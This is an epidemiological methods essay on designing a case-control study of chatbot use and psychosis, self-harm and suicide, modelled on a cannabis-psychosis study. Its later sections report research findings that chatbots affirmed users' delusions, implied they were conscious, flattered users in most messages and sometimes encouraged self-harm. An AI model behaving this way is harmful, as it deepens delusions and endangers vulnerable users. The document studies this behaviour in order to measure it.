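A case-control study provides the comparison with non-users that case reports and incident databases lack. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one on chatbot use and psychosis, self-harm or suicide. No registered study has come to light either, though investigators may have registered one without publicising it. The closest research addresses different questions. The Vanderbilt team read the notes only of patients whose records mentioned AI. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a project with Stanford University that examines patients' chat logs, but does not present it as a case-control study.

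A chatbot study could copy much of the design of an earlier study of cannabis and psychosis. In *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder*, Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues (2019) compared 901 people who had a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 controls from ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil. Their data came from EU-GEI, a research project on how genes and environment contribute to psychosis. As with chatbots, many people use cannabis, few become psychotic, and people already becoming ill may use more of it.

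### Defining a case without reference to chatbots

In the EU-GEI study, a case was a person aged 18 to 64 who lived in one of the study areas and came to a mental health service with psychosis for the first time. Researchers regularly checked the services in each area for these patients, so they did not depend on doctors to choose which ones to refer. They excluded people already treated for psychosis and people whose symptoms came from a physical illness or acute intoxication. They then used a standard checklist to give each patient a research diagnosis.

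This definition doesn't mention cannabis. A chatbot study must likewise define its cases without reference to chatbot use, so it can't use "AI psychosis" as its case definition. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the published version of the Vanderbilt study, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) defined AI psychosis as chatbot use that worsened psychosis. All 28 patients in that group had therefore used a chatbot. A study with these patients as its cases would have no unexposed cases, so its odds ratio would be infinite whichever controls it used, even if chatbots protected people from psychosis.

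Knowing about a patient's chatbot use can also affect the clinician's diagnosis. A psychiatrist who hears that a patient talks to a chatbot all night may be quicker to diagnose psychosis than one who hears only that the patient cannot sleep. To prevent this, a second clinician could make the research diagnosis from notes with every mention of chatbots removed.

Researchers also need to separate new illness from relapse. Someone who has had psychosis for ten years may use chatbots heavily because they lost their job and friends to the illness, and that use cannot have caused the original illness. The words "first episode" in a medical record are not enough to exclude such people. Of Vanderbilt's 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 were in a first episode and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five were in both groups. Those patients may have been hospitalized for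 depression or another illness, but researchers would have to read the older records to confirm this.

In a study of relapse, the cases would be people with a known psychotic illness who relapse, and the controls would be people with the same kind of illness who are still well on the day the case relapses. Healthy people could not serve as controls because they cannot relapse.

### Sampling controls from the source population

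Controls show how common the exposure is in the source population. *Case–control studies* (Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2012) illustrates this with a hypothetical town where, on an average day, 120,000 women aged 15 to 45 have no heart disease and 40,000 of them take the contraceptive pill. In one year, eight pill users and four other women have a first heart attack. The incidence is 8 per 40,000 woman-years among users and 4 per 80,000 among the others, so the rate ratio is 4.

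A researcher who did not know how many women took the pill could ask a random sample of 600. About 200 would be users and 400 non-users, and (8 × 400) ÷ (4 × 200) also equals 4. The 600 controls give the same answer as a count of all 120,000 women because the proportion of users is the same in both.

This works only if the study would have counted each control as a case had that person developed the illness. In a study of psychosis, someone who lives outside the study area would not qualify as a control, nor would someone who would have gone to a private clinic the study does not cover.

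The date on which researchers sample controls matters a great deal because chatbot use has grown so quickly. Suppose a certain kind of use rises steadily from 20% to 60% of the population over a two-year study and has no effect on psychosis. About 40% of the cases would be exposed. If researchers chose all the controls on the last day, 60% of them would be exposed and the odds ratio would be 0.44, as if this use prevented psychosis. If they chose all the controls on the first day, the odds ratio would be 2.7.

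Vandenbroucke and Pearce recommend density sampling, in which researchers choose one or more controls each time a case occurs, drawing them from the people at risk at that moment. Someone chosen as a control in March who becomes a case in October counts as both.

Each case has an index date, and its controls get the same one. Researchers count only exposure before that date. If a patient's symptoms began on 1 March 2026 and the patient first saw a psychiatrist on 1 June, researchers might ask the patient and the controls about chatbot use in the twelve months before 1 March. If they used 1 June as the index date instead, they would count three months of use during the illness, which the illness itself may have caused (reverse causation).

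#### Matching

Researchers often choose controls who match each case in age, sex and area. Psychosis usually begins in young adults, and young adults may also use chatbots more, so a random sample of all adults would contain too few people comparable with the cases. Matching makes better use of a limited sample, but the analysis must still take the matched factors into account, because the controls no longer have the same mix of ages as the source population. With one matched control for each case, the odds ratio depends only on pairs that differ in exposure:

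OR = pairs in which only the case was exposed ÷ pairs in which only the control was exposed

If there were 44 pairs of the first kind and 22 of the second (illustrative), the odds ratio would be 2.

Matching on too many things can hide an effect. If heavy chatbot use causes psychosis partly by keeping people awake, matching on sleep would remove that part of the effect. Matching on hours of phone use would produce many pairs in which both people used chatbots heavily, and these pairs contribute nothing to the odds ratio.

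The EU-GEI researchers used local population data to set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity instead of matching individuals. Most sites recruited extra young people, so the researchers weighted each control in the analysis to restore the make-up of the local population.

### Calculating the odds ratio

Suppose researchers establish the chatbot use of 500 people with a first episode and 1,000 controls (all the figures are illustrative):

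| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive chatbot use before the index date | a = 48 | b = 50 |
| No intensive use | c = 452 | d = 950 |

The odds of exposure are a ÷ c among cases and b ÷ d among controls. Dividing one by the other gives

OR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (48 × 950) ÷ (50 × 452) = 2.0

The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the same formula as for the reporting odds ratio in the previous section, runs from 1.3 to 3.0. The formula adds up 1/a, 1/b, 1/c and 1/d, so the width comes mostly from the two smallest counts, 48 and 50. Recruiting more people who did not use chatbots intensively would therefore hardly narrow the interval. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a poor choice of controls.

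The odds ratio is calculated the same way as for reports of side effects, but it is more meaningful here because the controls represent everyone in the area who could have become a case, including people who had nothing to report.

### When the odds ratio equals a risk ratio or a rate ratio

The odds ratio estimates different quantities depending on how researchers choose the controls. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) gives the example of a common illness that affects 6,000 of 20,000 exposed people and 3,000 of 20,000 unexposed people over ten years, so the risk ratio is 2.

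| Where the controls come from | What the odds ratio estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the population at the start | Risk ratio | 2.00 |
| People at risk when each case occurs | Rate ratio | 2.18 |
| People who are still well at the end | Odds ratio in the whole population | 2.43 |

These results differ because almost a quarter of the population fell ill. They would be nearly the same for a rare illness. In an illustrative example, if the yearly risk of a first episode rose from 25 to 50 per 100,000, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio in the whole population would be 2.0005.

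Density sampling estimates the rate ratio even for a common illness, but *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* points out that the rate ratio must stay constant over time. If researchers ignore the date in their analysis, the proportion of people exposed must stay constant too. Matching on calendar date deals with growth in chatbot use, but it does not help if one version of a chatbot is more harmful than the next. A single odds ratio for two years would then average over several versions, so researchers would need to report results for shorter periods.

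A case-control study cannot measure anyone's absolute risk by itself. A third of the people in the example above had psychosis, but only because the researchers recruited two controls for every case. To calculate the risk, they need the incidence in the same population from another source:

incidence in unexposed people = overall incidence ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

where p is the proportion of the population exposed and RR is the risk ratio. Multiplying the result by RR gives the incidence in exposed people.

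The overall incidence of psychosis varies widely between places. National Elf Service's *Daily skunk cannabis use associated with a 5-fold increase in psychosis risk* (2019) cites a roughly tenfold difference between Santiago in Spain and southeast London. Di Forti and colleagues give adjusted rates of 21.0 per 100,000 person-years in Bologna and 45.7 in London. As an illustration, if 5% of people in each city used chatbots intensively and this doubled their risk, the extra cases per 100,000 intensive users would be 20 a year in Bologna and 44 in London. The odds ratio would still be 2 in both cities.

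### How many cases a study needs

Researchers first choose the smallest odds ratio they want to be able to detect and estimate p₀, the proportion of controls exposed. From these they calculate the proportion of cases they would expect to be exposed:

p₁ = OR × p₀ ÷ [1 + p₀ × (OR − 1)]

The number of cases, with one control for each, is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

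This is the trial formula from the first section, with the proportions of people exposed in place of the risks of illness. It again assumes 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Controls exposed | Cases needed if OR = 2 | Cases needed if OR = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,390 | 7,950 |
| 5% | 510 | 1,680 |
| 60% | 150 | 420 |
| 95% | 960 | 2,430 |

A study is most efficient when many people are exposed and many are not. If nearly everyone uses a chatbot, unexposed people become scarce and the number of cases needed rises again. More controls can partly make up for a shortage of cases. At 5% exposure and an odds ratio of 2, two controls per case would reduce the number of cases needed from 510 to about 420, four to about 375, and ten only to about 350.

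If any chatbot use at all doubled the risk, a study of "any use" in the United States would need only about 150 cases. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey in which 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, close to the 60% for which the table gives 150 cases. But suppose, as an illustration, that only intensive use doubles the risk, and that 5% of people use chatbots intensively while another 55% use them lightly. The odds ratio for any use would then be 1.08, and a study would need about 10,300 cases to detect it. If light use grew until 95% of people used a chatbot, the odds ratio would fall to 1.05 and the study would need about 128,000 cases. Comparing intensive users with everyone else would require 510 cases in either scenario.

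A survey of young adults also suggests that "any use" is too broad. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that those at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have ever used generative AI, but were more likely to use it several times a day or for more than 30 minutes a day. A study that recorded only "any use" would have missed this difference. The survey measured risk and use at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Heavy use is also hard to define, as the next section discusses.

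### Selection bias and the choice of controls

Selection bias occurs when the people in a study differ in exposure from the people they are supposed to represent. Its size depends on the proportion of each group that takes part. If Sa, Sb, Sc and Sd are those proportions for the four cells of the two-by-two table, then

observed OR = true OR × (Sa × Sd) ÷ (Sb × Sc)

Low participation does not by itself bias the odds ratio. If 70% of cases and 20% of controls take part, regardless of how much they use chatbots, the fraction equals 1 and the odds ratio is correct. If participation differs by chatbot use only among controls, with 20% of intensive users and 30% of the others taking part (illustrative figures), the fraction is 1.5 and a harmless chatbot appears to raise the risk by half.

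#### Controls from the general population

A random sample of local residents is the best choice in principle, but it is hard to obtain. *Social and spatial heterogeneity in psychosis proneness in a multilevel case–prodrome–control study* describes how researchers recruited EU-GEI's controls in one part of England. They invited 20 general practices, and 14 refused. They approached more until they had ten, then invited 150 patients from each to reach a target of 105 controls. Elsewhere in the project, researchers sampled postal addresses. According to *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder*, they sent a letter and then visited each address at least four times, at different times of day and on different days of the week.

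To find enough people from groups that are harder to recruit, such as young men, EU-GEI sites also advertised on the internet and in newspapers and left leaflets in shops, stations and job centres. For a chatbot study, online advertisements would be risky because they reach people who spend a lot of time online, which could make chatbot use look more common than it is and hide a real effect. Advertisements that mention chatbots would be worse. EU-GEI's recruitment materials did not mention cannabis, and researchers could similarly describe a chatbot study as research on health and daily life.

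#### Controls from hospitals

Patients in hospital for another reason are easier to find as controls and more likely to agree to take part. Vandenbroucke and Pearce note that the early studies of smoking and lung cancer used such controls. The control patients should come from the area the hospital serves, and their illnesses should be unrelated to the exposure. Including patients with a mixture of illnesses reduces the bias if one of those illnesses turns out to be related to it.

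That condition is hard to meet with chatbots because people use them to ask about their symptoms. Someone who has been in pain for three months may have consulted a chatbot every day. If, for illustration, 10% of hospital controls and 5% of the population used chatbots intensively, a study would estimate a true odds ratio of 2 as 0.95. Patients with a sudden injury, such as a broken wrist, would have had less reason to consult a chatbot beforehand.

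#### Controls with another psychiatric diagnosis

Researchers could also choose as controls people who come to the same mental health service with depression or anxiety. These people have gone through the same referral process as the cases, and clinicians can ask both groups the same questions. But lonely or anxious people may turn to chatbots for support, so these controls probably use them more than the general population does, which would again hide an effect. If intensive use doubled the risk of both depression and the illness under study, the odds ratio comparing them would be 1, and the study would miss the harm.

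If researchers choose controls from a company's list of users, they leave out everyone who does not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Such a list could still help researchers compare heavy users with light ones.

A study could recruit two control groups, one from the general population and one of people with a recent injury. Reluctance to join a study affects the first group more, and chatbot use prompted by illness affects the second. If comparisons with both groups gave similar results, either bias would be a less likely explanation.

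### What the cannabis study found

EU-GEI researchers approached 1,519 patients with a first episode, of whom 356 (23%) refused. In the end 1,130 took part, along with 1,499 controls. Di Forti and colleagues left out six of the 17 sites, one because it had recruited no controls and five because they were small and had too much missing data. At the remaining 11 sites, 266 of the cases and 84 of the controls had used cannabis daily, while 528 cases and 1,061 controls had used it never or only occasionally. These counts give an odds ratio of

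(266 × 1,061) ÷ (84 × 528) = 6.4

with a confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.3. After the researchers adjusted for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs as well as age, gender and ethnicity, the odds ratio was 3.2 (2.2 to 4.1). Daily users of strong cannabis had an odds ratio of 4.8 compared with people who had never used cannabis, and daily users of weaker types had one of 2.2. Such a gradient is what one would expect if cannabis were a cause, although people who are more unwell might also choose stronger cannabis.

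The researchers then estimated that 20.4% of first episodes would not have occurred if nobody had used cannabis daily. This figure, the population attributable fraction, is roughly the proportion of cases who were exposed multiplied by (OR − 1) ÷ OR, or 0.295 × 2.2 ÷ 3.2. The researchers stated that it is meaningful only if the entire adjusted association is causal.

Critics focused on that assumption. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to daily cannabis use, potency and psychosis*, Amir Englund of King's College London called the study impressive but said it could not show whether strong cannabis caused psychosis or people with psychosis preferred strong cannabis. David Nutt of Imperial College London noted that the cases used other drugs more than the controls did and came from different social backgrounds. He also suspected that many had a short-lived psychosis induced by cannabis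 rather than an illness such as schizophrenia. The researchers had excluded acute intoxication and adjusted for other drug use, but they could not know how each patient's illness would develop.

Genes were another possible explanation. In comments published in MDedge's *Cannabis use, potency linked to psychotic disorder risk*, Suzanne Gage, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, noted that people with a genetic predisposition to psychosis may also be predisposed to use cannabis. According to the Cato Institute, Gillespie and colleagues made a similar objection in June 2019.

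Five years later, Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues tested this explanation in *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* (2024), using DNA from 405 of EU-GEI's cases and 693 of its controls. They calculated each person's polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with schizophrenia. People with higher scores were not more likely to use cannabis heavily, and the odds ratio for daily use of strong cannabis was 5.09 (3.08 to 8.43) after adjustment for the score. These results make genetic confounding less likely but don't exclude it, because the score captures only part of a person's inherited risk.

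Selection bias was also a concern because the patients who refused were older and more often women and white. Di Forti and colleagues recalculated an odds ratio of 5.7 for daily use under a range of assumptions about who took part. The estimate stayed at 5.7, but the interval widened from 4.4–7.5 to 3.5–9.4.

A first study of chatbots would probably face the same objections, and it could prepare for them by collecting DNA, drug histories and details of early symptoms from the start. The cannabis researchers could ask about a person's usual pattern of use over a lifetime. That question would be less useful in a chatbot study, because most people have used chatbots for only a few years and the products have changed repeatedly in that time.

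### Hospital-treated self-harm

In a study of self-harm, a case would be a person who comes to an emergency department after harming themselves. The hospital records when the person arrived, so the index date is much more precise than for psychosis. Researchers can therefore examine chatbot use in the day or week before that date, as well as the year before. Controls would be people of similar age and sex who live in the hospital's catchment area and had not harmed themselves by the index date.

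Some people go to hospital for self-harm many times. A study of first episodes should exclude cases and controls with any earlier hospital-treated self-harm. A study of repetition should draw both cases and controls from people who have been to hospital for self-harm before, just as a study of psychotic relapse needs controls who already have the illness.

Many people who harm themselves never go to hospital, and a chatbot might influence whether they do. Suppose half of people who harm themselves normally seek treatment, but 60% of those who use chatbots intensively do, because the chatbot advises them to. The odds ratio would be about 1.2 even if chatbots had no effect on self-harm, so advice to seek treatment would make chatbots look harmful. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, warns that chatbot use may instead delay professional help. That would make a harmful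 chatbot look safer. Researchers could partly check for either bias by repeating the analysis with only the most medically serious cases, who are likely to reach hospital whatever a chatbot tells them.

### Suicide

Researchers can use death registers to find nearly all suicides in an area, with the date of death as the index date. Controls would be people of similar age and the same sex who lived in the same area and were alive on that date. Because suicide is rare, the study would have to cover a large population. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 11.0 deaths per 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 in 2021. At that rate, finding 510 cases in one year would require covering about 4.6 million people in that age group.

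Finding out what the dead person did is harder. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System combines death certificates with the findings of police, coroners and medical examiners. Trained staff summarise each investigation in two short narratives. Information about online activity comes mainly from relatives, friends and searches of the person's devices. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues used the narratives for 29,124 people aged 10 to 24 who died by suicide between 2013 and 2022. Those data end weeks after ChatGPT's release, so they can show how well the narratives record online life in general but not what part chatbots played.

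The staff who write the narratives told the researchers that the circumstances they include are likely to be relevant to the death. But relatives, investigators and the writers all leave things out, so researchers cannot conclude that a person did not use a chatbot because the narrative does not mention one. Only 34.4% of the narratives contained any of 51 words or word stems connected with online activity, such as "text" and "social media", although more than 95% of young Americans have access to a smartphone by the age of 17. The narratives also vary in detail, and those for males and some ethnic minorities are shorter.

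Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues state that these data alone cannot show the risk associated with an activity, because they cover only people who died. Adding living controls would not solve the problem if researchers just asked them about their chatbot use. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each group used chatbots intensively, and that death investigations recorded this for 30% of the users who died, while interviews identified 90% of the living users. The study would find exposure in 1.5% of cases and 4.5% of controls. The resulting odds ratio of 0.32 would make intensive chatbot use appear to prevent about two in three suicides among users.

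Controls who died in other ways, for example in accidents, would at least have records from a similar investigation. But investigators who suspect suicide have a reason to read the person's messages that they usually lack after a car crash. Drivers who die in crashes may also differ from the general population in how they live, including how much they use chatbots.

In a psychological autopsy, researchers interview someone close to the person who died. To make the comparison fairer, they also interview someone close to each living control, rather than the control, so that both groups depend on the same kind of informant. The information may still be inaccurate, because relatives seldom see a person's conversations with a chatbot, and grief or publicity may affect what they remember.

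Willingness to be interviewed can also bias the result. A family that has found disturbing conversations on a phone may be eager to talk to researchers, or may decline on a lawyer's advice. If, for example, 60% of families of intensive users took part and 40% of other bereaved families did, while participation among controls did not depend on chatbot use, the odds ratio would be 1.5 times its true value. Researchers could measure part of this bias by checking whether official investigations mentioned chatbots more often for the families who agreed than for those who refused.

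## Defining and measuring chatbot use

Researchers need a definition of exposure that applies equally to cases and controls. "Uses a chatbot" is too coarse because it groups a student who has lecture notes summarised once a week with someone who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours every night. If only intensive use is dangerous, a study of "any use" needs far more cases to detect the harm, as the previous section showed.

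### How a broad definition hides a risk

Suppose a health service covers four million people, of whom 60% use chatbots and 5% use them heavily. Suppose also that heavy use triples the yearly risk of a first episode of psychosis, from 25 to 75 per 100,000, and that light use has no effect. All these figures are illustrative.

| Chatbot use | People | First episodes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600,000 | 400 |
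| Light | 2,200,000 | 550 |
| Heavy | 200,000 | 150 |

The 2.4 million users have 700 first episodes, or 29.2 per 100,000, so the risk ratio for any use is only 29.2 ÷ 25 = 1.17. More generally,

RR for any use = 1 + (heavy users ÷ all users) × (RR for heavy use − 1)

A study would need about 2,800 cases to detect an odds ratio of 1.17, but only about 175 to detect the tripled risk in heavy users by comparing them with everyone else. A ratio as small as 1.17 would also be hard to distinguish from modest confounding, even though 100 of the 150 heavy users who fell ill would otherwise have stayed well that year.

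Grouping all heavy users together can cause the same dilution. If only one heavy user in five has the kind of conversation that triples the risk, the risk ratio for all heavy use falls to 1.4, and a study would need about 2,500 cases. A study that measured those conversations directly would need about 800 cases, even though only 1% of people have them.

A narrow definition of chatbot use is better only if it captures the kind of use that causes harm, so researchers need usage data detailed enough to test several definitions. They should also name their main definition before they see the results. If they tested twenty definitions and chatbot use had no effect on psychosis under any of them, they would still expect about one to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

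### What a study needs to record

Parikh and colleagues propose a framework borrowed from air pollution research, which distinguishes the pollution in a city's air from the amount a particular resident breathes in. Ambient AI exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use AI, such as those that rank news or help a hospital decide which patients to see first. Personal exposure is direct, deliberate use of AI.

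A chatbot study measures people's own chatbot use, but those it counts as unexposed can still be exposed indirectly. They may hear about conscious machines on the news or receive advice that a friend got from ChatGPT. If this indirect exposure raised everyone's risk equally, a comparison of users with non-users would miss the effect.

Parikh and colleagues divide an individual's exposure into five dimensions: access (devices, internet connection and skills), tool portfolio (which systems the person uses), intensity, purpose and dependency. These dimensions can vary independently. In the national survey they analyse, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates. Health-related use followed a different pattern and was most common among Black adults, at 30% compared with 17% overall, though some of the groups were small.

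Dependency is the hardest of the five to interpret, because a person may come to rely on a chatbot as a result of becoming ill. The list also leaves out details that matter for psychosis and suicide, above all what the chatbot wrote. A fuller record would include the following:

| Dimension | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product | Every chatbot the person used |
| Model version | Model name and dates of use |
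| Frequency and duration | Days per week, hours per day, length of the longest conversations |
| Time of day | Hours of use when the person would normally sleep |
| Purpose | Work, health questions, emotional support, companionship, role-play |
| Memory and persona | Whether earlier conversations carry over, and any character the chatbot plays |
| Replies | Whether the chatbot affirmed a delusion, discouraged self-harm or directed the person to help |

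The model version matters because different models reply differently to the same person. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had different models write new replies to 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Behaviours such as endorsing a false belief or implying that the chatbot was conscious appeared in 32% of the tests of GPT-4 Turbo, 50% of those of GPT-4o and 16% of those of GPT-5.4. Researchers also need the date of each conversation, because companies can update a model without renaming it.

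The length of a conversation can also affect a chatbot's replies. When the same team added 350 earlier messages to the history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Someone who writes 400 messages in one conversation may therefore have a different exposure from someone who spreads them over twenty. A memory feature, which carries details from old conversations into new ones, might have a similar effect, but the team did not test one.

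Personas can be hard to detect because users do not always set them through a menu. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. A record of the account's settings would not show this persona.

### Multiple versions of treatment

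Unlike patients who take the same tablet, people who use the same chatbot for two hours a day receive different replies, because the chatbot adapts to what each of them writes. An update can also change the replies. Parikh and colleagues describe this as a problem of "multiple versions of treatment", meaning that a single label such as "daily use" covers exposures that may have different effects.

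An odds ratio for such an exposure can be accurate, but it is an average. If exposed and unexposed people would otherwise have the same risk, and the outcome is rare, it estimates

RR = w₁ × RR₁ + w₂ × RR₂ + …

where each w is the share of exposed people who received that version and each RR is that version's risk ratio. Suppose version A triples the risk and version B reduces it by a fifth, to 0.8 (illustrative). If half of heavy users had version A in 2025, the ratio would be 1.9. If only a tenth had it in 2026, the ratio would be 1.02. Two flawless studies a year apart would seem to contradict each other, and neither would give the risk from either version.

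Researchers could use the average ratio of 1.9 to estimate how many illnesses would not have occurred in 2025 if nobody had used chatbots heavily, but not to predict the effect of withdrawing version A. The ratio would fall to 0.8 if everyone who used version A switched to version B, which researchers would know only if they had estimated each version's effect separately.

Researchers can group conversations that have the same effect on risk, rather than study each person's conversations as a separate treatment, which would be impossible. Nobody yet knows which differences between conversations affect risk, so researchers could start by grouping use by product, model and date, and then divide those groups by how the chatbot replied.

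### Comparing the instruments

No single instrument captures all these dimensions.

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Use of all products, purpose, people who never use chatbots | Exact times, most model versions, wording of replies |
| Clinical interview | The part the chatbot plays in the person's life | The same details, unless the patient shows the conversations |
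| Screen-time record | Minutes and time of day for each app | Purpose, replies, use on other devices |
| Exported conversation log | Messages and replies, often with times and model names | Deleted conversations, other products |
| Company log | Many users, exact versions and settings | Diagnoses, other companies' products, people who use no chatbot |

#### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap and work for people who have never used a chatbot, but their categories are often broad. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, asked whether respondents had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Someone who asked one question a day and someone who talked for five hours a day could both answer "daily or almost daily". *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* measured daily use in bands, from under 30 minutes to over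 four hours, and asked eight questions about reliance on chatbots. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a study from Saudi Arabia, asked women how often they used AI for each of five purposes, such as understanding symptoms or seeking reassurance, but did not distinguish between AI products.

People may also misjudge what they use chatbots for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared 52 people's accounts of their chatbot use with their conversation histories. They grouped personal questions by which of eight roles the chatbot was asked to play, such as making a decision for the user or editing a message. Only 12 people named the role that classification software found most often in their messages, although some may have understood the roles differently from how the software applied them.

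#### Clinical interviews

Unlike a form, an interview lets a clinician ask follow-up questions. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, point out that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" provides little useful information. Their interview guide covers the patient's use of AI, the reasons for it, emotional attachment, and effects on beliefs, safety and daily life. Their example of a better note records that a patient uses ChatGPT for one to two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving, feels understood by it, but does not prefer it to people.

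Nobody has validated this guide, and the review *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated screening questions about patients' use of AI. Researchers would also have to adapt the guide, because Hudon and colleagues intend it for patients whose AI use seems clinically relevant, whereas a case-control study requires asking every case and control the same questions. Some of the guide's questions, such as how AI has changed the patient's sleep, require the patient to judge cause and effect. Researchers should instead ask separately about hours of use and hours of sleep.

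#### Screen-time records

Phones can record the time of use more reliably than people remember it. In a study of 657 American adolescents reported by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), an app recorded an average of 50 minutes of phone use between 10 pm and 6 am on school nights. Ms. A's history suggests that a study should check whether people lost sleep to long chatbot conversations, and similar data on chatbot apps could show this.

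These records are hard to collect. According to *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, research apps can process detailed event logs on Android phones, but Apple restricts access, so iPhone users often have to send screenshots of a summary. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* cites studies in which only 13% to 35% of participants uploaded their records. A tracking app installed after someone has become ill would also not record their earlier use.

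Other software can record what users type. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) used a parental monitoring app to collect the keystrokes of 3,363 young people in AI apps. Keystrokes show the topics a user raises but not the chatbot's replies.

#### Exported and company logs

An exported log contains both sides of the conversation, but the quality of the file varies. ChatGPT's export format includes times and model names. When Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 delusional users, some people sent PDFs without these details, and the team could not identify the model for nearly half of the users.

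ChatGPT stores each conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or request a new reply. Moore and colleagues analysed one branch of each tree and left out hidden system messages, which can influence the replies. If a user rejected three cautious replies and kept a fourth that confirmed a delusion, an analysis of one branch could include only the fourth.

People who donate logs may not resemble those who refuse. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, a requirement that excluded most light users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who donated Character.AI logs had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single than those who did not donate. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026)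 found almost no difference in use between 425 established ChatGPT users who donated further data and 342 who did not, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. Neither comparison shows whether people with psychosis would donate as readily as healthy controls.

Company logs could avoid some of these problems if researchers had access to them. They cover far more people and could include the exact chatbot version and the hidden instructions behind each reply. But someone who talks to three companies' chatbots would appear as three separate users, each with only part of the exposure. Researchers could ask everyone in a study the same questions and use logs from some participants to check and correct the answers.

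### What the logs of delusional users contain

Conversation logs can provide detailed information about chatbot use. A Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues examined logs from 19 users, who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. The team found the users through the Human Line Project, journalists, and a survey that sought people whom chatbots might have harmed. It excluded logs without evidence of delusions. Where the model was known, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

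The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's. These covered sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and gave every relevant code a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes that needed greater certainty.

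To check the model's labels, three human raters read each of 560 messages, 20 per code. Half were messages the model had flagged and half were random. The model's labels matched the majority of raters 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57), and most of its errors were false positives. Among the 280 random messages, the model marked the code as present in 49 and the raters in 25, so its raw counts may be nearly twice as high as human counts.

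| Code | Average share of messages | Flags that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implied that it was conscious | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The finding that chatbots often claimed to be conscious is therefore much more reliable than the finding about grand significance. The paper also reports some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

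Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. According to the automated codes, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help soon after 56.4% of the confirmed messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm soon after 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is uncertain because raters had confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating self-harm in the validation sample. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Only three users wrote more than four of the suicidal messages, so the percentages mostly reflect replies to a few people.

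When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked for longer.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots flatter users who become delusional more than other users. Chatbots may flatter healthy heavy users just as often, in two-thirds of their messages. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these 19 people and are not a way to identify delusional conversations.

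### Coding replies in a case-control study

A case-control study would need a similar coding system, because nobody could read hundreds of thousands of messages by hand, but the coding would need stricter checks. The raters who checked the Stanford coding were all authors of the paper, on a team that included one psychiatrist. To judge whether a chatbot affirmed a delusion or responded well to a suicidal user, a study should have several clinicians who did not design the codes rate each message independently, and it should report their agreement for each code separately.

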